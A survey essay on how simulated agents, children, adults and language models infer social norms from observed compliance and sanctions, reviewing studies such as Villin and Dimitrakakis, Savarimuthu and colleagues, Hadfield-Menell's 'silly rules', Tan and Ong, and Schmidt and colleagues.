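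Suppose a chef keeps carrying finished dishes to the counter. He may enjoy delivering food, or he may want to please a colleague who does. If he keeps delivering when he works with someone who cares only about cooking, he probably enjoys it himself. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that n + 1 people can be enough to tell such motives apart if the learner knows exactly how they behave and sees each of them in two sufficiently different groups. The learner can then determine everyone's altruism exactly and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. The groups must differ enough to satisfy the same kind of rank condition that Rolland and colleagues found for experts in different environments.

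They tested this in randomly generated games with three players and 512 possible states, using a pool of four agents. Given 200 recordings of one group, their best method had an error of 0.352 in its estimates of altruism, where 1 is no better than guessing. With the same number of recordings spread over four groups, the error fell to 0.024. Another of their methods improved much less, from 0.059 to 0.040. It assumes that agents play a particular noisy equilibrium, which these agents did, so it may have needed the variety less.

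They also simulated a kitchen with three mildly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked at any one time. The best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.076 with data from one pair and 0.008 with data from all three pairs. Its error in estimating what the chefs wanted for themselves fell from 0.225 to 0.016. Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the estimates to build artificial partners with different levels of altruism. When they built partners from a rival method's estimates, making a partner more altruistic did not help the chef it worked with, and sometimes made things worse.

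This model has no norms. Each person has one level of altruism, which stays the same from group to group. If one kitchen had a norm of passing ingredients to whoever needed them, the same chef would seem kinder there than elsewhere, which the model doesn't allow. Following chefs between kitchens could still help a learner find such a norm, because differences in a chef's behaviour probably come from the kitchens, while the chef probably accounts for what stays the same. The learner would also have to check that the kitchens didn't pay their chefs differently.

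### A shared constraint need not be a norm

These methods differ in what they assume:

| Method | What people share | What the learner already knows | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | A constraint | Everyone's goals and how actions work | They obey the constraint, though they may pursue their goals badly |
| Lindner and colleagues | Limits on average behaviour | Which features of behaviour matter | They stay within the limits, and are near-optimal if the learner is to do as well as possible |
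| Shah and colleagues | Forbidden squares | The map and the number of types of traveller | They never enter a forbidden square, and favour rewarding routes |
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | A distribution of values | Who is related and who belongs to which group | They usually choose what they value most |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | Nothing beyond the form of the model | How actions work | They are near equilibrium, and know what the others want |

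The methods that assume perfect obedience cannot handle violations, and neither can Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method. If the sample included one reckless driver, Lindner and colleagues' learner would include his driving in its safe region. Shah and colleagues' learner could never classify a square as forbidden if even one person had crossed it.

A constraint that everybody obeys may still not be a norm. The travellers on the six-by-six map were physically unable to enter the water, so the learner found an obstacle. The maze walls were closer to a norm, because the robot could have walked through them. But the penalty for doing so came from the simulation, and no other agent disapproved. Shah and colleagues give the example of drivers, who are all subject to physical and legal constraints, and their method does not distinguish between the two.

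As with the coin refund, the difference shows when circumstances change. People may start to walk across a pond if it freezes over, but a rule against walking on the grass still applies when the grass is frozen.

### Are the norms in there at all?

Matthias Scheutz and his colleagues at Tufts University object to representing norms as rewards. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, give three reasons. The usual reward functions depend only on the present situation, so they cannot express norms about the order of events. For example, whether a shopper may leave a supermarket depends on whether she has paid, which cannot be determined from her position at the door. These reward functions are also hard to interpret and may not carry over to new environments.

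Scheutz and Little add in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that a machine trained on rewards can only rank some actions above others. It has no norms to reason about, so it cannot cite one to justify what it did or recognise that two conflict.

A designer can solve the problem with the order of events by including the relevant history in the description of the situation, so that standing at the door after paying and standing there without having paid count as different situations. Kasenberg and Scheutz do something similar by tracking the agent's progress on each norm. The designer still has to know which parts of the history matter.

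Estimating the constraint separately from the goals also partly answers the complaint about interpretation. Chou and colleagues argue that an explicit unsafe region can be easier to interpret than a reward function, and that a constraint shared across tasks can help with new ones. A list of forbidden squares is easier to read than the neural network that represented the maze, although Kim and colleagues could check the network square by square. Neither shows why a square is forbidden. Conflicts also remain a problem, because Kim and colleagues assume that an agent can always satisfy the constraint. Oldenburg and Tan's learner answers more of the complaint, because it represents each candidate rule explicitly and uses rewards to infer whether people are following it.

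But stating norms explicitly does not separate them from preferences. Kasenberg and Scheutz give their learner a set of norms in formal logic, and it estimates from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent gives each one. In their example, an agent on a three-by-three grid should spend its time in a "good" square and avoid a "bad" square on the direct route there. They call these both the agent's goals and its norms, and the calculation would be the same either way.

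Scheutz and Little assume that everyone they observe follows the same norms. Their learner treats an action as obligatory if everyone in a given situation does it, and as forbidden if nobody does. They acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one available. In their simulated supermarket, the learner can infer that shoppers must pay for their food. If all the shoppers took the shortest route to the milk, it would also infer that they had to. In a real shop, the staff would stop a customer who left without paying, but nobody would mind if she took a longer route.

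## Simulated learners that also see who is punished

Scheutz and Little's learner saw only shoppers who paid, so it never saw how the staff would treat a shopper who didn't pay. Other simulated learners also see how agents react to a violation.

According to Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, a group has a norm when its members agree on which actions are acceptable and which are not, and punish the unacceptable ones. Regular behaviour alone is not enough. People in Pittsburgh regularly wear coats, but this is not a norm because nobody would punish a person who went without one.

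The people who classify an act need not be the ones who punish it. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly label an act unlawful and citizen juries could declare the offender an outlaw. Iceland had no public enforcers, but other citizens had a duty to shun the outlaw and could take his property or even his life.

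Hadfield complains that many models of norms cover only what an agent should do and leave out punishment. She thinks anyone who wants to understand a group's norms should try to predict what its members will punish, because punishment sustains the norms. Members also have a reason to predict this, since those who don't join in a punishment may be punished themselves. Under Bicchieri's less demanding definition, only some of the people who follow a norm need to expect a penalty.

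### What a telling-off adds

The stranger in the cafeteria could not tell from a thousand trays whether diners were following a norm or collecting a coin refund, because 90 percent would return their trays either way. She can learn more from what happens to the 10 percent who don't.

Suppose one other diner sees each abandoned tray. If there is a norm, this witness objects 20 percent of the time. If there is only a refund, one witness in twenty is a busybody who objects 20 percent of the time, and the rest never object. The chance of an objection is then 0.2 with the norm and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 with the refund, so a single objection gives a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the norm. If the stranger initially thought a norm four times as likely as a refund, her odds rise to 80 to 1. A tray abandoned without an objection is weak evidence for the refund. The likelihood ratio for the norm is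 then 0.8 / 0.99, so it takes about 14 such trays to cancel one objection.

Who objects also matters. Ten rebukes from the same man still give a ratio of only 20, because he may be a busybody, whereas one rebuke each from two unconnected diners gives a ratio of 400.

Sanctions are less useful for distinguishing a norm from some shared tastes. People who enjoy tidying up have no reason to mind when others leave a mess. But people who can't bear a dirty table may shout at whoever leaves one, even if no rule forbids it.

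### Working back from a shout

*Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that infers from a sanction which rule was broken. Prohibitions are easier to infer than obligations, because the offending act should be somewhere in the events before the sanction. An agent breaks an obligation by failing to do something, so the record of events doesn't contain the offence.

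The example is a restaurant where customers are supposed to tip. A waiter shouts at a customer who ordered, ate, paid and left. The program takes the last few events before each shout and looks for sequences that the offenders have in common, such as paying and then leaving. It then looks for customers who also paid and left but were not shouted at. If all of them tipped in between, tipping becomes a candidate obligation, because the offenders left it out. Finally, the program asks another agent nearby whether the candidate is a norm.

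The simulated restaurant had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't, and four waiters who punished some of the non-tippers. When the program used only the last event before each shout, tipping was the only candidate norm in 5 percent of 20 attempts. This rose to 55 percent with the last three events and 85 percent with the last five. Using more events made no difference, because a customer did at most five things before a shout.

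Only about half the customers tipped, so a learner that just counted tips would have had little reason to suspect an obligation. The waiters' shouts made it much easier to find. But only the waiters punished anyone, and they were also the people who received the tips. Four waiters who simply wanted more money would have shouted in the same way. The program also has to recognise sanctions, which Savarimuthu and colleagues admit is difficult, and it does not infer the norm from behaviour alone, because it relies on other agents' answers to rule out false candidate norms.

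In another test, the waiters stopped punishing between steps 300 and 600. The agents began to drop the norm at step 400, and by step 500 none of them had it. After the punishments resumed, all of them had found it again by step 850. If a norm exists only while people enforce it, dropping it was correct. But the program deletes a norm whenever it stops finding sanctions, so it would also delete the norm if the punishments stopped because every customer had started to tip.

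### Agents that punish what others punish

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated agents that learn what their group punishes and then help to punish it. In one of two games, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it fills, so everyone would eat better if they all planted the same one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so a grey agent is usually one that relies on others to plant.

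Agents can zap each other at short range. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and the target loses 10 points if it is zapped again soon afterwards. Every agent receives a record of each occasion when one agent could have zapped another, including what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. Each agent uses this record to train a neural network classifier that estimates how likely the group is to punish in a given scene. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier estimates that probability at one half or more, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when the estimate is lower.

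Over 20 runs, these groups came closer to planting a single colour than groups without classifiers, and collected more reward even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. They didn't zap noticeably more often, so the improvement must have come from using their zaps differently. They also collected more reward over ten runs of the second game, which involved cleaning up pollution, but in that game they zapped more.

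These agents created norms as they learned, rather than joining a group that already had one. Accidents early in training could determine which norms formed. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

The classifier treats every zap as disapproval and every missed chance to zap as approval, but both readings can be wrong. Agents also zap rivals to get to a berry first, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may at first have learned something as simple as that. An agent that doesn't zap doesn't always approve, either. They compare this to counting every moment a driver doesn't honk at a nearby car as approval, even if the driver is shy or listening to the radio.

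When each agent could learn only from the sanctions it saw itself, groups in the pollution game still earned more than groups without classifiers, but less than groups with a public record. In another variant, the classifiers kept learning throughout training, and rewards rose early and then fell quickly. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why. One possibility is that once punishment has ended a behaviour, the classifiers get no more examples of it and stop classifying it as punished, so the behaviour comes back. In the main experiments, the researchers avoided the problem by freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps. But like a fixed list of norms, a frozen classifier can't follow later changes in what the group disapproves of.

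### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish important rules from what they call silly rules. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people, while following a silly rule, such as a dress code, directly benefits nobody. People may still care deeply about their silly rules.

The main example comes from ethnographers' work on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that learned arrow-making by watching them might leave out the steps that don't improve the arrow, and so violate Awá norms.

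All this apparently useless effort is a clue that a norm is involved. Oren and Meneguzzi's learner, which looks for unnecessary steps, might detect it without observing a sanction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see better evidence in how the Awá treat the one man who makes his arrows differently. His are 2.3 metres long and have bright feathers, and the others mock him. But he is also the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village, so it is hard to be sure how much of the mockery is about his arrows.

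Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help members find out whether their group enforces its rules. In their model, two members meet and are randomly assigned the roles of potential victim and bystander. An outsider then breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains R when the bystander is a punisher and loses R otherwise. If the rule is silly, the potential victim neither gains nor loses anything. In both cases, the members see whether the bystander was a punisher. They don't know what share of the group are punishers, and can leave if they come to think it is too low.

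Each member keeps a count α of punishers and a count β of non-punishers, and expects the next bystander to be a punisher with probability α / (α + β). The counts start above zero to represent the member's initial beliefs. If a newcomer starts with one of each, her estimate is 50 percent. After one important interaction with a punisher, it rises to 67 percent. If the group has enough silly rules that 19 silly interactions accompany each important one, she gets 20 observations while risking R only once. If 18 of those 20 bystanders are punishers, her estimate is 19/22, or 86 percent.

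Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if punishers lose nothing by being punishers, members' uncertainty about enforcement eventually stops lowering their payoff as the share of silly interactions grows. In practice, enforcing rules takes effort. In simulated groups of 100, where a victim could gain or lose 1 point, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when punishers lost 0.02 points in every interaction. When that loss was small enough, such groups did better than groups with fewer silly rules. They kept more of their members after a false alarm about the number of punishers, and broke up sooner when that number really had fallen too low for membership to be worthwhile.

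This argument covers only part of what a newcomer needs to learn, because the agents know every rule from the start and are unsure only about enforcement. A newcomer who has to discover the rules may find silly ones harder to learn, since she can't guess them by thinking about what would be useful.

### Practice at punishing

Köster and colleagues identify another possible benefit of silly rules. In their simulation, eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, the berries that agent gathers are worth only 1 point each. The delay makes it hard to learn which berry was responsible. In populations without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous kind.

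Other populations had a taboo on the poisonous berry. Eating one marked an agent with a change of colour that only the other agents could see. A punished agent lost 35 points. The punisher lost 20 points if the target was unmarked and gained 15 if it was marked. Agents in these populations learned to punish marked agents and then to avoid the berry. A third set of populations had this taboo and another on a harmless berry.

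For part of training, populations with a pointless second taboo earned more than those with only one taboo. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages and found a difference in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. They argue that two taboos led to more violations early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing, and that agents then learned to comply sooner because punishment was more effective. Late in training, populations with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though their environment contained twice as many.

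Köster and colleagues also put individual agents in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with two taboos punished a marked agent more readily and avoided the poisonous berry more than those trained with one. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39 and could have been due to chance.

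The mark showed the punishers in this simulation who had broken a rule, and the programmers rewarded them for punishing marked agents, so they did not have to infer a norm. The other agents learned which berries to avoid from penalties they received themselves. The result is good evidence that sanctions can teach a norm when they are frequent and reliable, but many real sanctions are infrequent and unreliable.

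### Compliance or sanctions?

In an orderly group, a newcomer may wait a long time to see a sanction. If one diner in ten leaves a tray and one in five of those is told off, she will see one telling-off for every 50 diners on average. If 99 percent of diners complied, she would see one for every 500. The wait can be even longer for prohibitions. With the earlier figures for whistling, 65 silent diners were enough to give a ratio of 20 in favour of a prohibition. But only 0.5 percent of diners would break it, and a fifth of those would be told off, so she would see about one telling-off per 1,000 diners. Oren and Meneguzzi designed their learner for orderly groups like these.

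The sanctions that do occur can be hard to interpret. Many are private, as when a host quietly stops inviting a rude guest. Some come late, like a bad review written days after a restaurant visit. If a diner jumps the queue, talks loudly on the phone and then leaves his tray behind, a glare on his way out could be about any of the three. Vinitsky and colleagues note that drivers honk to warn each other of danger as well as to punish. And a single hostile person can sanction others often without any support from the group.

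The main argument for learning from sanctions is that compliance is also ambiguous, and observing more of it may not resolve the ambiguity, as with the coin refund. Compliance also led Oldenburg and Tan's learner to wrongly infer a rule against moving when the river was very dirty. A learner that waited for a sanction would not have adopted that rule, because no agent ever punished another for moving.

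Oldenburg and Tan treat a sanction as both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply. In their formula for an agent's choices, a telling-off can raise P(v), the agent's belief that norm v exists, and C(v), the cost the agent expects for breaking it. One can rise much more than the other. A bully who hits anyone who takes his chair gives people a strong reason not to sit there but little evidence of a shared rule. Frowns from several strangers are much better evidence, though they do almost no harm. The experiments did not test this difference, because each agent had a built-in C(v).

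On this view, a learner can combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose nine of ten diners return their trays and someone tells off the tenth. The pattern of returns favours a norm over separate private preferences by about 2,800 to 1, and the telling-off multiplies that by 20 if busybodies are as rare as before. If the alternative explanation is that diners get a refund for returning trays, the pattern of returns favours neither explanation, but the telling-off still favours the norm by 20 to 1.

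Compliance should be more informative than sanctions when nearly everyone follows a burdensome rule, people want different things, and the learner knows roughly what those things are. The reverse should hold when many people break the rule, as in the restaurant, or when everyone has some other reason to follow it. To be informative, sanctions also need to be visible and to come from several people who have nothing to gain from punishing.

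Researchers could compare the approaches by giving two learners the same simulated community and hiding the sanctions from one of them. If violations were rare and agents had varied goals, the learner that can't see sanctions should do nearly as well as the one that can. If the researchers then paid every agent to behave a certain way, the first learner should start to infer norms that don't exist, while the second could check whether anyone objected when an agent behaved differently. But if every agent always behaved that way, neither learner could tell by watching whether the cause was a norm or the payment. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest that an agent in doubt could break the suspected rule itself and see whether it gets punished.

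## Experiments on how people infer norms

Programmers decide what a simulated learner treats as a punishment and what probability it assigns to norms before it observes any behaviour. People have their own assumptions about both, which psychologists have tried to identify. Many of their experiments use vignettes, which are short stories followed by questions. In others, researchers watch people play games or children correct a puppet.

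### One diner and one onlooker

Tan and Ong tested their account of norm inference on 200 people recruited online in the United States. In the tray scenario, a customer called Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray on the table. Another customer, Casey, sees this and either asks Bailey to return the tray or says nothing. In the littering scenario, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in the street, and Darcy either objects or doesn't.

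Tan and Ong considered three ideas that people might have about how norms work. A norm might influence people's actions directly, it might influence them by changing what people want, or it might do both.

Tan and Ong asked some participants how likely various things were, such as Bailey returning the tray despite not wanting to, with and without a norm. They put the average answers into a model of each idea and used Bayes' rule to predict what other participants would conclude from what Bailey and Casey did. They also tested a model with no norms and one with no desires. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average judgements.

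| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms influence wants and also actions directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms influence actions but not wants | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms influence actions only through wants | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants' answers about how norms work best fit the model in the top row. They thought that if there was a norm, Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray, and more likely to return it even when the question stated what Bailey wanted. For trays, though, this model predicted people's conclusions slightly less well than the other two models that included both norms and desires. Each correlation seems to compare only about eight averages, so such small differences mean little. Tan and Ong suggest that participants differed a lot, and that some may have had different ideas of how norms work.

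The model without desires did far worse than the others in both scenarios. The littering results better support Tan and Ong's claim that accurate predictions require both desires and norms. The tray results support it only weakly, because the model without norms tied with one of the full models in that scenario.

In both scenarios, participants thought the norm was less likely to exist after a violation, and more likely again if the onlooker then objected. They therefore used the behaviour of two people in different roles to judge whether the norm existed. But each scenario had only one actor and one onlooker, so the experiment does not test inference from a large group. For example, the results can't show whether people treat ten diners returning their trays at one meal as better evidence than one diner returning a tray at ten meals.

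Many participants were already sure of the norm before anyone acted, which made it hard to detect any effect of seeing someone comply. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a more alien setting, where people have no idea what the norms might be.

### Whom a rule covers

In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) used such a setting to study how people decide whom a norm covers. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into two invented groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants learned that the island had rules, then watched a video that pointed out four ribbon-wearers from one group and labelled each "This is against the rule." Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule, and whether a ribbon-wearing visitor was.

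The four offenders always came from the same group, but Partington and colleagues varied that group's share of the population. If the rule covers everyone and the group makes up a fifth of the island, the chance that four randomly chosen offenders all belong to it is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If the rule covers only that group, all four must belong to it, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the narrow rule is 625. If the group makes up four-fifths of the island, the ratio is only 2.4.

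| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Likelihood ratio for the narrow rule | Applied the rule to the other group | Applied the rule to the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 16 | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 1 | 71% | 72% |

People's answers changed in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but by much less. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior bias towards broad rules, but no single bias fits all the results. To match the participants, a Bayesian learner would have to start by considering a broad rule about 250 times as likely as a narrow one when the offenders' group was 20 percent of the island, 10 times as likely when it was 50 percent, and twice as likely when it was 80 percent.

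The results fit better if people treated the four offenders as a single piece of evidence. The learner would then only need to start out thinking a broad rule one to two times as likely in each of these cases. Grouping the offenders this way would be reasonable if participants suspected that the experimenters had chosen the examples rather than drawing them at random. A mixture of people with very different biases could produce a similar pattern.

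This experiment tests only part of norm inference, because participants knew that a rule existed and saw which people had broken it. They could not infer whom the rule covered from the inhabitants' behaviour, since ribbons were equally common in both groups. The labels worked more like sanctions, except that participants did not have to distinguish them from private grudges or warnings.

### One player or the whole group

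A newcomer who sees somebody do something also has to decide whether to expect the same from everyone else. *Learning how to behave* (Hertz, 2021) studied this with an online game in which 276 people each moved around a grid collecting stars alongside three computer-controlled players. Anyone could give up a move to zap another player, which put the target out of the game for three turns in one version and gave the target a small bonus star in the other.

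The computer-controlled players either zapped often or never zapped, and halfway through, new players who did the opposite replaced them. In the first half, participants zapped more when the other players did. They also adapted to the change, except that people who had spent the first half among players who zapped harmfully kept zapping at much the same rate when the new players never zapped.

Hertz compared three models of how participants learned. In the first, they learned about each player separately. In the second, they kept a single estimate for the whole group. The third combined the two and fitted the data best. In this model, seeing one player zap can also change what a participant expects of the others, and the size of the change depends on what the zap does.

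The next table shows how much one observation would change a participant's expectations, calculated from Hertz's average estimates. Each figure is the estimated probability that a player will zap when able to.

| What one player does | Estimate for that player | Estimate for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Zaps, harming someone | 45% → 68% | 45% → 52% |
| Holds back from a harmful zap | 45% → 40% | 45% → 45% |
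| Zaps, helping someone | 49% → 71% | 49% → 49% |
| Holds back from a helpful zap | 49% → 34% | 49% → 43% |

Participants took a helpful zap as evidence about only the player who fired it, but a harmful zap or a failure to help made them expect worse of everybody. They also learned little from players who refrained from harm, even though people behave this way when a prohibition works. People may therefore be slow to notice prohibitions even when there is good evidence for them.

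The computer-controlled players all behaved alike at any one time, so generalising from one to the rest was always correct. Hertz notes that the experiment therefore can't show how people learn when group members behave differently. The experiment also concerned descriptive norms. Nobody objected to a zap, and participants did not have to say whether they thought the others would approve of one.

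Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, argue that people playing a game together look for a shared plan rather than just predicting each other. Pairs of players had to pass each other in a corridor three squares wide and reach opposite ends at the same moment. Players who each chose the best reply to the other's past moves would often change lanes, and sometimes collide because both had changed. The 23 pairs who usually succeeded changed lanes in only 14 percent of rounds, close to the prediction of a model in which both players infer one rule for the pair. But players who repeated what had worked last time would also rarely change lanes. A rule about lanes is also closer to a convention than to a social norm, since both players wanted to get past.

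### Norms from a single action

Adults in these experiments mostly changed their beliefs in sensible directions. Young children sometimes infer norms from far less evidence. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), three-year-olds watched an adult do something pointless once, such as pulling an object towards herself with a hooked stick. A puppet that had been asleep then woke up and moved the object in a different way, and the experimenters recorded whether the child protested.

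Two experiments each tested 48 children, and each child saw four such actions. In one condition, the adult made eye contact with the child and said "Look!" before acting. In another, a stranger at the next table acted deliberately and ignored the child. In a third, the stranger moved the object by accident and said "Oops!"

In the first experiment, children protested in about 39 percent of trials after the adult had addressed them, 28 percent after the stranger's deliberate action and 9 percent after the accident. The second experiment removed any hint that the objects had a proper use. The adult pulled rubbish, such as a branch and a piece of bark, out of a bin bag, laughed at it and seemed to invent the action on the spot. Protests fell to 23, 20 and 5 percent in the same three conditions. In both experiments, the difference between deliberate actions and accidents was statistically significant,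 but the difference between the two deliberate conditions was not.

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the children had invented norms that existed neither in the adult's mind nor in their culture. Most of the time, though, the children did not protest, perhaps because some were shy. The researchers counted statements such as "You should not do it this way!" as protest, but they also counted it as protest when a child said "Push it with this one!" or told an adult that the puppet was doing it differently. A child who did either of these might just have wanted the puppet to play the same game.

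The warm-up may also have contributed. The puppet made obvious mistakes, such as putting a disk on a peg the wrong way round, and only children who had corrected or helped it at least once took part in the main experiment. Schmidt and colleagues answer that a general habit of correcting the puppet would have produced equal protest in every condition. But children may instead have learned that the puppet was bad at copying demonstrations. They would then have had less reason to protest when the action was accidental, because there was no demonstration to copy.

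### Copying pointless steps

Children also copy actions that don't help produce the result they want, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a typical experiment, an adult might tap a box with a feather before opening it, and the child taps it too. The child may think the tap helps to open the box, especially if she can't see how the box works. She may also think that tapping is how people do it.

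The experiments themselves can encourage children to think there is a norm. In most of them, every demonstrator includes the useless step in a way that looks like teaching. Evans (2018) points out that children may conclude that the experimenter expects them to include it, or that they ought to. If so, they have worked out what the adults in the room want, and might behave differently among people who disagreed about the step.

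Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, in *The rationality of (over-) imitation*, attribute the copying to children's growing understanding of causes and social constraints. They argue that people can represent one action as serving several goals at different levels. A child might see an adult as getting a toy out of a box, and also as opening the box in a particular way. If the child thinks opening it this way is part of the goal, leaving out the tap would be a mistake.

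Children copy selectively. Zhao (2023) showed 93 children aged four to six how to put tokens into a tube to earn stickers. Each child saw one of two demonstrations, both of which included extra actions that reduced the number of stickers the child could earn. The extra actions resembled a ritual in only one of them. Children who saw the ritual copied it faithfully, while the others ignored the extra actions and earned as many stickers as they could. Neither copying whatever an adult does nor caring only about stickers would explain this difference.

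### From common to right

Learning what most people do can also change people's views of what is right. Partington and colleagues describe studies by Steven Roberts and others in which children heard that Glerks eat green berries and Hibbles eat red ones, but not that anyone minded which they ate. The children still said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat a red berry.

Adults make similar inferences. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, by Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, reports six studies in which 2,671 participants rated various behaviours before and after being told that either 20 or 80 percent of people engaged in them. When participants learned that a behaviour was common, they raised their estimates of how much others approved of it and judged it more moral. When they learned it was uncommon, both ratings fell, but by less.

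Participants changed their minds more about fairness and matters of convention than about harming people or personal preferences. This is roughly what Bicchieri's account predicts, since it holds that social norms depend on what others do and expect, whereas moral rules and private tastes do not. Participants' own moral views also changed less than their beliefs about what other people consider moral.

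The word "normal" mixes frequency and approval in a similar way. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe divided 92 people into three groups and asked one for the average amount of various things, another for the ideal amount and the third for a normal amount. People thought the average person watched about four hours of television a day, but about three was normal. For 14 of the 20 things, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. So a newcomer who asks whether something is normal may get an answer that combines what people do with what they think they should do. The newcomer can't tell how much of each the answer contains.

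### An error or a sensible prior?

If the children in the second experiment by Schmidt and colleagues thought there was a norm, they were wrong, because nobody had a rule about pulling bark with a branch. But such a mistake doesn't show that they learn badly, because starting beliefs that suit the situations a learner usually meets can still mislead it in an unusual one. When adults deliberately do something with no obvious purpose, such as putting the fork on the left of the plate, they are often following a custom. Few people would privately want to do such a thing, so seeing it even once can be good evidence of a norm.

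Breaking a real rule can also be worse for a child than following one that doesn't exist. Suppose following a rule takes 1 unit of effort, and breaking a real one brings a scolding as bad as 20 units of effort. The child should then comply whenever she thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the rule exists. A child could therefore copy almost everything adults do while believing that most of it was optional. This explains copying better than it explains protest, since a child who only wanted to avoid a scolding would have little reason to correct a puppet.

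People's readiness to infer norms is easier to defend if they drop the inference when the evidence is against it, and to some extent they do. Children rarely protested after accidents, and they ignored actions that involved a sacrifice but didn't look like a ritual. Adults applied the island's rule more narrowly when all the offenders came from a small minority. But the children who watched the adult laugh at a branch from a bin bag had good reason to think she was making the action up, and they still protested in about a fifth of trials.

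Schmidt and colleagues did not show the children a second adult using the objects differently. If children saw five adults each move the bark differently and still corrected the puppet, they would be ignoring the best evidence that no norm exists. If they no longer corrected it, inferring a norm from one adult would look more like a reasonable guess.

Adults can usually safely infer approval from how common a behaviour is, because people tend to approve of what most of them do. This inference fails in cases like the littered parking garage, where many people did something most Americans probably disapproved of. Inferring that a behaviour is right because it is common also requires assuming that most people have good reasons for what they do, but a restaurant that turned away Black customers would have looked entirely normal to its regulars. The participants in the six studies seem to have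 partly distinguished between the two inferences, since they changed their own moral views less than their beliefs about other people's.

### What vignettes can and cannot show

A vignette lets researchers change one fact and leave the rest of the story the same. Tan and Ong could keep Bailey's wishes fixed and vary only whether a norm existed, which nobody could do in a real cafeteria. They could also ask participants separately what Bailey wanted and whether there was a norm, whereas Bailey's behaviour alone reflects both. Vignettes are therefore well suited to finding out how people think norms and wishes combine, and whether people's conclusions follow from their own assumptions.

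But a vignette leaves out part of what a newcomer has to do. Tan and Ong's participants read the suspected norm in words and rated how likely it was to exist. A newcomer has to think of the rule herself, out of all the rules that might explain what she sees. She also has to notice the behaviour, and Hertz's players learned little from others' restraint even when there was not much else to watch. Nobody tells her that 80 percent of people do something, so she has to estimate the figure from the few people she happens to see, some of whom may be copying each other.

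Deutchman and colleagues list other limits of their studies. They recruited participants online, so the results may not hold for people in other societies. They used a small number of real behaviours that participants probably already had opinions about. They also asked people what they intended to do, and people don't always do what they intend.

Games avoid the last of these problems, since players have to act. But Hertz's game, for instance, measured only what people did and expected others to do, not whether they thought a norm was involved. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* distinguishes norms from regularities by their social consequences. On that view, a player who starts zapping because everyone else does may have learned only a regularity.

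Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, put children in a position closer to a newcomer's by briefly exposing them to a realistic but unfamiliar social environment. They tested whether the children would infer how generous or helpful people there were and extend this to behaviour they hadn't observed. They report that the children adjusted their own behaviour to fit. A child who shares more in a generous place may have inferred that people there expect it, or she may just be joining in. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by watching whether she objects when another child keeps everything.

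## Tests of language-model agents

Before anyone in the story had acted, many of Tan and Ong's participants were already sure there was a norm of returning trays. Language models raise the same difficulty for tests of norm inference, because they learn from vast amounts of text. A model that keeps quiet in a simulated library may have inferred the rule from the other readers' behaviour, or it may have learned the rule in training.

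### Norms that models already know

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured how much models know about everyday norms in the United States. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations into 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating for every scenario.

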